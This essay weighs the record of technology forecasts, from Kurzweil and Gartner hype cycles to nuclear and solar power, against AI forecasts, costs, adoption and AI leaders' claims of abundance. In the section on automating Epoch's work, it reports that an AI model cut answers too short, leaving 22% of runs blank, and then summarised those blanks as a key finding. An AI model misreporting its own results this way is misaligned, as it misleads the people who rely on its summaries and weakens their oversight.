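For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000 in a 1967 book. The panel judged fewer than half to be good and timely forecasts, but about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. Albright argued that forecasters did better there because computing had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so they could extend the trend.

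This matters for 3D printing because its promoters took most of their comparisons from computing, while forecasts about physical things have a worse record.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years ahead | Event happened near the predicted year | 38% to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more ahead | Same | 14% |
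| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Panel called the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20 to 30 years ahead | Technology ready or on sale, with partial credit | 76% |

Forecasts also did fairly well in two smaller studies that Kott and Perconti describe. One looked back after 30 years at a 1981 exercise, which had predicted that nine scenarios for mental health care would happen and nine wouldn't. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The other study covered TechCast, a project that predicts when technologies will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries. Its forecasts were typically off by one to three years at a ten-year horizon. The TechCast study comes closest of these studies to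 testing claims about adoption, but it apparently relied on expert opinion to decide when a technology had reached 30%.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to check

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for better evidence on behalf of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He examined the existing studies and commissioned a new one from Fye and colleagues' team, but concluded that he could learn little from any of them.

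Some forecasts were hard to check because their wording was vague. A 1964 forecast put the arrival of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

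Success rates also mean little without a measure of how hard the forecasts were. Anyone can score well by predicting that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. Muehlhauser therefore wanted to compare forecasts with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, but older studies rarely allow this. Fye and colleagues compared the forecasts they studied with random guesses and concluded that the long-range forecasts did worse, but Muehlhauser did not find their model of random guessing convincing.

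Printer sales are a rare case where a forecast can be compared with a simple baseline. A projection at the 2012 growth rate came much closer to actual sales in 2018 than Gartner's forecast did.

Forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had apparently never included a later check of their results. He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies of expert political judgment avoided most of these problems, because their questions had clear answers and the experts gave probabilities. Accuracy declined towards chance at horizons of around five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people cite the result. Still, Tetlock's questions, such as whether a party would keep its majority, were very different from the question of whether a machine will replace factories.

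### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for specific years in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which makes him easier to check than most futurists. He judged 78% of his predictions right and nearly all the others close. Volunteers who scored his predictions for 2009 found about as many wrong as right. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right would have counted only 10% to 20% as correct.

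The gap is so wide partly because many of Kurzweil's predictions had several parts. If three independent parts each have a 60% chance of being right, all three will be right only 22% of the time (0.6³), but a judge who scores them separately will report 60%. A comment on *Assessing Kurzweil the results* makes a similar point about how scorers split up the text, and adds that "X is Y" can mean that X is always Y, usually Y or Y at least once.

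The predictions for 2019 did worse. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 judgments of 105 statements. About 12% of the judgments were "true" and another 12% "weakly true", while half were "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. These were about lifelike virtual contact, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. The statement with the best score, which did not depend on new technology, was that the human underclass would still be an issue.

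Some of Kurzweil's readers suggested that he was usually right but about a decade early. Being a decade early would still be a serious error by his own standard. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying technological change because businesses often fail by getting the timing wrong.

Two of his failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would be remote, came true for a while in 2020. The technology had been good enough for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way until the pandemic. Both predictions would have counted as successes before 2020 under Kott and Perconti's readiness test, but not under an adoption test.

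### How often technologies recover from hype

The Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle in 1995 and named its low point the "trough of disillusionment". Gartner has published a chart almost every year since, each placing a few dozen technologies along the curve.

Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's hype cycle charts in 2016 after finding that apparently nobody else had. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints his opening description of the 1995 chart. Object-oriented programming had become so common that people no longer noticed it, "emergent computing" had vanished, and speech recognition had looked nearly ready but needed decades more. By his count, more than 50 of over 200 technologies appeared on the charts in only one year. His firm's summary, Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*,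 says that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more data. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. Of those that reach the disappointment stage, six in ten don't recover. If both estimates describe the same set of technologies, about half reach that stage (0.2 ÷ 0.4). The other half either avoid it or had not reached it when the data ended.

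A 40% chance of recovery would have been a useful starting point for anyone judging consumer 3D printing in 2016 or 2020. It is far from both the zero chance implied by declaring the market dead and the certainty of people who treat a crash as a stage on the way to success.

The classifications behind these percentages are debatable. The Economist gave home 3D printers as an example of a technology that had not come back "in any meaningful sense", in a year when makers shipped about 4.1 million of them. Whether that counts as a recovery depends on whether the measure is sales or the hope of a printer in every home. Mullany had counted both 3D printing and cloud computing among the few technologies that had roughly followed the whole curve, but The Economist says cloud computing rose in a fairly straight line with no bust.

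Changing names are another problem. Gartner moved from general 3D printing to separate entries for consumer and classroom printing, among others, and a researcher has to decide whether these are one technology or several. When a name disappears, the technology may have failed, become ordinary or merged into something broader, or Gartner's analysts, who choose the list for paying clients, may have lost interest in it. The analysts can mark a technology as likely to become obsolete, but the curve itself always ends in successful adoption.

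Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania told The Economist that hype-cycle evidence is "vibe-based data" and hard to use for firm conclusions. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for the pattern and found inconsistencies. *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 conference abstract, still calls the evidence mixed. It describes a simulation in which expectations, media attention and technical progress affect each other, and early runs produce an overshoot like that in Gartner's curve. The simulation offers a plausible mechanism for hype cycles but doesn't estimate how common they are.

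### Three promises of abundance

None of these studies scores abundance claims separately, so the only evidence is individual cases. The most famous case is nuclear power. In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter".

Historians disagree about whether Strauss meant nuclear fusion or fission, but fission seems more likely. His son and a biographer said that he was thinking of fusion, on which the United States had a secret research programme. But a few days after the speech, a television interviewer asked him about the remark and about commercial power from "atomic piles", which were fission reactors. Strauss repeated the prediction and compared such electricity to water, which many homes received without a meter. Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear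 Regulatory Commission, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support the fusion reading.

The comparison with water also shows that Strauss wasn't promising free electricity. A utility can drop the meter and charge a flat fee if supplying an extra unit costs it almost nothing. Nuclear fuel is fairly cheap, but someone has to pay for the reactors, which are very expensive to build. Rifkin's argument about near-zero marginal cost also leaves out such upfront costs. Nuclear plants now supply about 9% of the world's electricity, and utilities meter it like any other.

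In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would position atoms and build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including copies of themselves. Their products would cost very little because they would need only cheap raw materials and hardly any labour. In 1995 he told Wired magazine that he expected a molecular assembler by 2015.

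Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that it was impossible because the machine's "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers and that the ribosome already builds proteins from molecular parts. The ribosome shows that some molecular manufacturing is possible, but not that engineers can build a machine that makes nearly everything, or do so cheaply. Gershenfeld's personal fabricator faced the same difficulty at a larger scale.

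Desktop fabrication is the third case, and Bowyer's "unlimited wealth" has not arrived either. Three failures in three cases are very little evidence against such forecasts. If 63% of them came true, three independent ones would all fail about 5% of the time (0.37³). These cases also aren't fully independent, since Drexler and Bowyer both relied on machines that copy themselves.

Some narrower promises of abundance have come true. Thomas Edison is supposed to have said around 1880 that electric light would become so cheap that only the rich would burn candles. An hour's work now buys tens of thousands of times as much light as it did in 1800, and most people who light candles do it for pleasure. Long-distance phone calls have also become so cheap that many people make them without thinking about the cost. But in each case one good became nearly free while housing, food and care did not.

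### Solar power and mobile phones

Some forecasts have also been far too low. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, projected about 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. By the end of 2024 it had roughly 1,900 gigawatts, nearly eight times the projection.

The projection implied growth of about 12% a year (244/23 = 10.6 times over 21 years). Actual growth to 2024 was about 34% a year. China's exports of 3D printers have grown at a similar rate, 32% a year, since 2017. Gartner, by contrast, overestimated printer sales.

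In the IEA's defense, its scenarios show what would happen under stated policies and are not forecasts. Governments adopted stronger policies than it had assumed, including large subsidies in Germany and China. But its projections stayed low even after several years of faster growth, and readers used them as forecasts. Solar panels had also been getting cheaper for decades, the kind of trend that Albright thought made computing predictable.

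According to a widely repeated account, McKinsey advised the American phone company AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 mobile phone users by 2000. The United States alone had more than 100 million by then. Three decades later the same firm overestimated what consumers would gain from 3D printing, so its forecasts have erred in both directions.

Even solar power, whose adoption far exceeded forecasts, has not made electricity free. On sunny days wholesale prices in some markets fall to zero or below, but households still pay for the grid, storage and power at night.

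### Choosing the cases

Any new technology belongs to many reference classes, which can have very different base rates. Desktop 3D printing can be classed as a household machine, a manufacturing process, a digital technology or a subject of abundance claims. A forecaster in 2012 who chose digital technologies might have started from Albright's 80%, while one who chose failed promises such as Strauss's would have started near zero. This is the reference class problem, and no formula solves it, because each class shares some features with the case and lacks others.

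A class made up of famous failures also understates how often such forecasts come true. People remember "too cheap to meter" because it didn't happen, while Edison's remark about candles now sounds too obvious to count as a forecast. Suppose 100 people made bold promises about cheap goods and 20 were right. If later writers recall half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes, they will discuss 40 failures and two successes, and the success rate will look like about 5% instead of 20%.

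A sceptic who picks desktop printing as a warning about some other technology is choosing a case whose outcome is already known, and so is an enthusiast who picks solar power. It is better to choose the class of forecasts before looking at the outcomes, as Albright did by taking all 100 items on Kahn and Wiener's list. Where no such list exists, it helps to try several classes and see how much the success rate changes.

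Forecasts are more comparable when they rely on similar mechanisms than when they use similar language. Bowyer and Drexler both promised wealth from self-copying machines, so the reasons one machine stalled help in judging the other. Nuclear power came with a similar promise but otherwise has less in common with either.

### How much hype should change the odds

Many arguments about new technologies treat the excitement itself as evidence. Enthusiasts say that so many clever people can't be wrong, and sceptics say that they have heard it all before. Bayes' rule shows how far either argument should move someone. It multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how common the evidence is when the claim is true divided by how common it is when the claim is false:

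new odds = old odds × P(hype | transforms the economy) / P(hype | doesn't)

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of technologies that transformed the economy were hyped beforehand, and that 80% of those that didn't were hyped too (nobody has measured the real rates). Hype would then be 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, times as likely for a technology that transforms the economy as for one that doesn't. Someone who gave a technology a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) before hearing the hype should now give it about 11%. On these numbers, hype is very weak evidence in the technology's favour, so it is a mistake to lower the estimate because of it.

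With the same numbers, a lack of hype would be more informative than hype. Only 10% of the transforming technologies went unhyped, compared with 20% of the others, so a lack of hype would halve the odds that a technology would be transforming, reducing a 10% probability to about 5%.

The result depends mainly on what share of unsuccessful technologies were hyped. If only 30% were, hype would triple a technology's estimated odds of success, raising the probability from 10% to 25%. Gartner's charts can't provide this share because they mostly list technologies that had already attracted attention. A proper estimate would need a list of obscure failures, and few people keep such a list.

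Evidence for a forecast is stronger when it is rarer among technologies that failed. If 60% of transforming technologies had a long record of falling costs beforehand, against 15% of the others, such a record would multiply the odds of transformation by four and raise a 10% probability to about 31%. Solar power had such a record in 2009. Desktop printers had become much cheaper by 2013, but the cost that mattered for displacement was that of making the goods, and a printed comb still cost far more to make than a moulded one.

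### Fair starting probabilities

For a forecast that many people will adopt a technology by a stated date within ten years, about 40% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it will come true. Fye and colleagues' 38% to 39% supports this estimate, and The Economist's recovery rate happens to be similar. For a date 11 to 20 years away, Fye and colleagues' 14% is the best available figure. If "adoption" only means that people can buy the product, Kott and Perconti's 76% is a better guide.

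No study gives the rate at which widely adopted machines displace older ways of making or doing things, so any number is a judgement. Digital cameras displaced film, and home washing machines took most of the work of commercial laundries. Microwaves, bread makers and sewing machines mostly added to existing methods without displacing them. If the probability of wide adoption is 0.4 and one widely adopted machine in four displaces the older method, the starting probability of displacement is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%.

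Abundance is even less likely. If one displacement in ten made most material goods nearly free, a generous assumption given that none has done so yet, the probability would be about 1%. This figure is only a rough guide, since halving all three inputs gives about 0.1% and doubling them gives 8%. A claim about a single good, such as light or phone calls, deserves a higher probability because that has happened several times. A claim that goods will become cheap by any route, including better factories, also deserves a higher probability.

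## How forecasts about AI have fared so far

Most people who forecast desktop printing expected too much, too soon. Forecasters of AI have erred in both directions, depending largely on what they were forecasting. A capability forecast concerns what an AI system can do, such as solve a hard maths problem. A forecast of use, which is a kind of adoption claim, concerns how many people will take up the system or pay for it. A forecast of economic effect concerns jobs, output or prices, as the displacement and abundance claims did. Since 2025, AI capabilities and revenue have exceeded most forecasts, while the boldest forecasts about work have come true late or not at all.

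### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, by 2030. Some readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared that article and other people's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026.

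The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
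| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
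| Date when AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, not yet formally validated |

The hours in the third row are the time a skilled person would need for the task. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the leading AI companies. Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests in the first two rows, so the typical forecaster missed by more than he did. He had not expected FrontierMath to reach 97% until 2030.

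The maths forecast was the worst of them. The researchers gave their forecasts in December 2024. In September 2026, about 28 years before their median date, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems, so the median date looks far too late even if that solution fails. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, so his Brier score is 0.86 (0.93²) if the solution holds up. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted such progress, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI forecasts, had called his prediction "pure fantasy".

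*AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, underestimated revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But overall, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 80%, a development forecast to take two years would take two and a half.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks tiny.

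Gartner made the opposite mistake with printers. It assumed that a burst of fast growth would continue, but the growth slowed. Neither case is a reliable guide to the next, though simple methods do seem hard to beat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in a 2022 tournament, neither superforecasters nor experts were more accurate than simple algorithms on short-run questions. Superforecasters and experts scored almost the same, so the experts' advantage in Todd's comparison may not extend beyond the recent surge in AI.

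Todd's six rows are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a single unexpected speed-up in AI progress raised scores in maths and programming, and probably revenue as well. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had an article to defend, although he is frank about his misses. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

A different selection makes AI forecasters look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the "loudest public predictions". Of the five that had a result by August 2026, only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. One of the four failed predictions was that radiologists would be obsolete. The other three were about what AI would do by 2025. The head of Anthropic predicted that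 it would write 90% of code, the head of Tesla that it would be smarter than any human, and the head of OpenAI that it would join the workforce as agents.

That is one in five, compared with two in eleven for desktop printing. Five results are too few to establish a rate, but the ledger is a fairer comparison with Bowyer and Reichental than Todd's panels are, because it also covers people with something to promote, while Todd's panelists mostly have no product to sell. Some of the ledger's misses may also come true late, as Gartner's did. If company leaders' six-month forecasts take up to 18 months to come true, many will count as misses under a strict deadline despite being no more than a year late.

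### Users, revenue and cost at a similar age

MakerBot shipped its first kits in April 2009, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The printing figures below come from four to six years after the first kits, and the AI figures from three to four years after ChatGPT's release, so AI has had slightly less time.

| Measure | Desktop printing, 2013 to 2015 | AI, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 163,999 printers sold in 2014 | 800 million people using ChatGPT each week |
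| Revenue | About $200 million from printers in 2014 | $100 billion a year for two companies |
| Cost | Average price of $1,208 in 2013, $1,451 in 2015 | Cost of a given test score falling 13-fold a year |
| Repeat use | Many owners gave up after a few prints | Near-daily use more than doubled |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the figure of 800 million in October 2025, so it is a low estimate for late 2026. But the comparison favors AI a little, because anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free, while a printer cost over $1,000 and took up a desk. Revenue is a stricter test. The printing revenue figure is rough because it is 2014 sales multiplied by the average price in 2013, but no reasonable correction would close a gap of several hundred times. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about four times what the whole 3D printing industry, including industrial printing,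 earned in 2025.

The evidence on repeat use is weaker. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reports growth in near-daily use of AI. For 3D printers, the only evidence is Deloitte's remark in 2015 that many people lost interest, and no survey from those years measured near-daily use.

The most striking difference between AI and desktop 3D printers is how fast their costs fell. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests. It fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 92% a year, or a 13-fold fall. Desktop printer prices fell from an average of $1,208 in 2013 to about $350 in 2020, or only about 16% a year.

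One of Roodman and Bye's examples is a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 a score of 75% cost $0.30 a question, and just under 18 months later it cost $0.0004. This drop is much faster than 13-fold a year because costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

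The rate at which costs fall depends on the test. In Roodman's longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which uses tests of maths, science and games of skill, costs fell faster in maths than in games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold a year on one maths test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Even the slowest of these declines is much faster than the fall in printer prices.

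Nils Lehr, a reader of the article by Roodman and Bye, objected that investors were subsidizing prices. If AI companies sell at a loss, prices can fall faster than costs. For Anthropic, at least, this can't explain most of the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its computing costs at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, and Todd puts its revenue that September at about $65 billion. Anthropic also has to pay salaries and other costs, but its revenue exceeds its spending on computing.

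### Driverless cars and radiologists

In 2016 Ford promised to launch a ride service by 2021 using cars with no steering wheel. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Neither happened, and the start-up developing Ford's system closed in 2022.

Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, so the forecast of driverless cars by 2020 was correct by Kott and Perconti's readiness test. Fortune reported that by November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, though it had paused freeway rides after several of its cars entered a construction closure. Americans make several hundred million car trips a day, so Waymo's share is still well under 0.1%.

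Forecasts that ordinary people would ride in driverless cars look too early rather than mistaken, because the obstacles have been getting smaller. Waymo's cars now work in several cities, and each new city is further evidence that the first was not a special case. The forecast that driverless cars would replace human drivers by the early 2020s was wrong. A company that planned its factories around that forecast would have lost its money, even if driverless cars do replace human drivers in the 2030s.

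In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better within five years. He added that it might take ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still train radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had over 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to The New York Times.

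Hinton made a claim about what AI could do and drew a conclusion about jobs. The claim held up much better than the conclusion, since AI does read some kinds of scan very well. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, carry out procedures, discuss results with other doctors and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. If AI makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals can order more scans, and the work left for people may grow. So the forecast looks more wrong than early, because better image reading alone would not have made it come true.

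In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton admits his mistake about jobs. Bolt concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs. Radiology alone can't support so broad a conclusion, because it has strict licensing and rising demand, and many office jobs have neither.

### From test scores to finished work

Epoch AI tested AI on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to human staff. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a colleague would have rejected or revised their work on every job.

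Astra's trial experiment was mostly good, but Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted the summary would have learned something false, and it took a person who understood the experiment to catch the error.

Newer models still fall short of the employee standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met the standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score roughly the same on the index that Epoch AI builds from test scores. That 17-point difference is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of useful work.

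Results on paid freelance jobs are similar but have changed faster. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate AI's work as at least as good as a paid professional's on projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this share rose from 2.5% at the index's release to 15.8% with Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series. Some of the gain came from better software around the model.

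A simple calculation shows why a 13-fold fall in price may change little here. Suppose a client tries AI first and pays a person if the result is not good enough. Let c be the cost of the AI's attempt, r the cost of checking it, H the cost of hiring the person and q the chance that the AI's work is acceptable. The expected cost is

c + r + (1 − q) × H

Trying AI first saves money only if its success rate, q, is greater than (c + r)/H, the cost of computing and checking divided by the cost of the job without AI. For example, if a job costs $100 without AI, computing costs $1 and checking costs $20, AI must succeed more than 21% of the time. Making computing 13 times cheaper lowers that threshold only to about 20%, so a success rate of 15.8% is still too low. If computing still costs $1 but the success rate rises to 50%, the expected cost drops to $71.

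(This assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the checker never makes a mistake. A person can often repair a failed attempt, which helps AI's case.)

AI already meets the required standard on some tasks. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Charts are also quick to check, and Epoch AI now partly automates making them. Hong and colleagues expect the economic effect to grow as more tasks reach the required standard. This may happen quite suddenly, since a task that AI does to 95% of that standard still needs a person.

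Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the best general case for slow economic effects. They accept that AI is a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of economic effects more than AI's abilities will. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote.

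Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulation. If a drug takes 12 years to reach patients and discovery accounts for four of them, even instant discovery leaves eight. They ask whether regulators could shorten those eight years by approving faster kinds of testing, and they criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, citing the resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers.

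Rapid revenue growth doesn't refute this argument, because a company can buy AI long before it reorganises around it. At the end of 2025, 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help. That was more than forecast, but over nine in ten tasks were still done without it. Kapoor and colleagues would find it harder to explain a large effect on output or employment within a few years in industries that had hardly changed their rules or the way they work.

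### AI and 3D printing compared

The Economist's 2024 article on AI losing hype used home 3D printers as a warning of what might happen to AI. Since then, AI has instead become more capable and more widely used by nearly every measure.

Other writers compare AI to more successful technologies. In an interview transcript published by Farnam Street, *Benedict Evans*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans calls AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only" that. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to be one too. A normal technology in this sense could still transform the economy over several decades.

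Desktop 3D printing is a poor guide to AI's capabilities. The best home printers of 2026 still extrude plastic, as the first RepRap did, and cannot make a motor or a chip, whereas the range of things AI can do has widened every year. Printing is an equally poor guide to how widely people use AI, since fewer than 2% of homes in the main markets had a 3D printer fifteen years after MakerBot's first kits.

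The comparison with 3D printing works better for economic effects. The $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn in a year is a little under 0.1% of world output, and 3D printing's revenue is about 0.14% of the value added in manufacturing. Both shares are small after years of excitement. Revenue doesn't measure benefit, and the AI figure leaves out every other company that sells AI, but these shares show that even a very popular product can be far from changing most of what an economy does.

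A sceptic who cites 3D printing therefore needs to identify a limit on AI that, like the printer's limit on materials, stays in place while everything else improves. Physical work is a plausible candidate. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the newest models are "almost" AGI, but only for intellectual tasks on a computer, and notes that this excludes the physical world, dealing with other people and most actual jobs. Open-ended judgement is a weaker candidate, because AI's success rate on freelance projects has already risen sixfold.

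## Claims that AI will end material scarcity

An AI that works only on a computer can't make goods nearly free, because someone or something still has to grow the food, build the houses and drive the trucks. The heads of several leading AI companies have predicted abundance, and they mostly expect robots to take over this physical work. Their reasons are similar to those Bowyer and Gershenfeld gave for desktop fabrication.

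### What the AI leaders have predicted

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. With both and good governance, he added, "we can theoretically have anything else". He thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. He also wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was well within grasp, borrowing Strauss's phrase about electricity. Like electricity, intelligence is an input to other goods, so their prices also depend on the other inputs.

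Elon Musk went further in 2024, when he told a technology conference that there would be "no shortage of goods or services". Fortune (2026) reports his predictions that work will be optional in 10 to 20 years and that money will eventually "stop being relevant", provided AI and robotics keep improving. Tesla's *Master Plan Part IV* (2025) declares that "growth is infinite" and describes the company's task as eliminating scarcity. It says this will be extremely difficult, but gives no date or measurable target. Around the same time, Musk predicted that 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from its humanoid robot, Optimus. Axios' *Musk* (2025) notes that Tesla's car deliveries had been falling worldwide, which gave him a reason to direct investors' attention elsewhere.

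Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more careful about limits. *Machines of Loving Grace*, which he published in October 2024, describes what might happen in the five to ten years after "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It lists five things that would hold such AI back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too complex to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Amodei's "dream scenario" for poorer countries was growth of 20% a year, which he thought would raise sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 a person to China's current level in five to ten years. Ten years of such growth gives about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years gives only about $5,000. Either increase would transform millions of lives but would not end scarcity.

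Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) summarises his earlier essay as suggesting that sustained growth of 10–20% a year may be possible. The summary leaves out the earlier essay's references to a dream and to poorer countries. The omission matters because poor countries can grow quickly by copying what rich ones already do, an option rich countries don't have. Several East Asian countries grew at about 10% a year this way.

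Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has talked of "radical abundance" after AGI if all goes well. In May 2026 he thought AGI could arrive within four years, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He has also said on a World Economic Forum podcast that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory", which leaves little basis for a confident forecast about prices.

| Speaker | Claim | Due | Stated limit | Can anyone score it? |
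|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Robots do real-world tasks | 2027 | "May" | Barely, since robot vacuums already do |
| Altman | Intelligence and energy abundant | 2030s | Anything else also needs good governance | Only after someone picks a price |
| Musk | Work optional | 10 to 20 years | AI and robotics keep improving | In part |
| Musk | Money irrelevant | None | Same | No |
| Tesla | Scarcity eliminated | None | "Extremely difficult" | No |
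| Amodei | 20% growth in poorer countries | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | "Dream scenario" | Yes, if people agree when the clock started |
| Hassabis | AGI | About 2030 | "Could" | Only with an agreed definition |
| Hassabis | Radical abundance | After AGI | If all goes well | No |

Amodei's growth figure is the only claim that a statistician could check without first inventing a standard, and he offered it as a goal. As with 3D printers, the boldest claims are the hardest to check. All four men run companies that sell AI or robots, and Amodei worries that AI companies can sound like propagandists when they describe the technology's benefits. But Gou's commercial motive for dismissing 3D printing didn't make his arguments wrong, and the arguments about AI should likewise be judged on their merits.

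### Robots that build robots

Altman imagines people making the first million humanoid robots by conventional means, and those robots then digging the ore, driving the trucks and running the factories to make more robots. This extends Bowyer's argument about self-copying printers to a whole supply chain.

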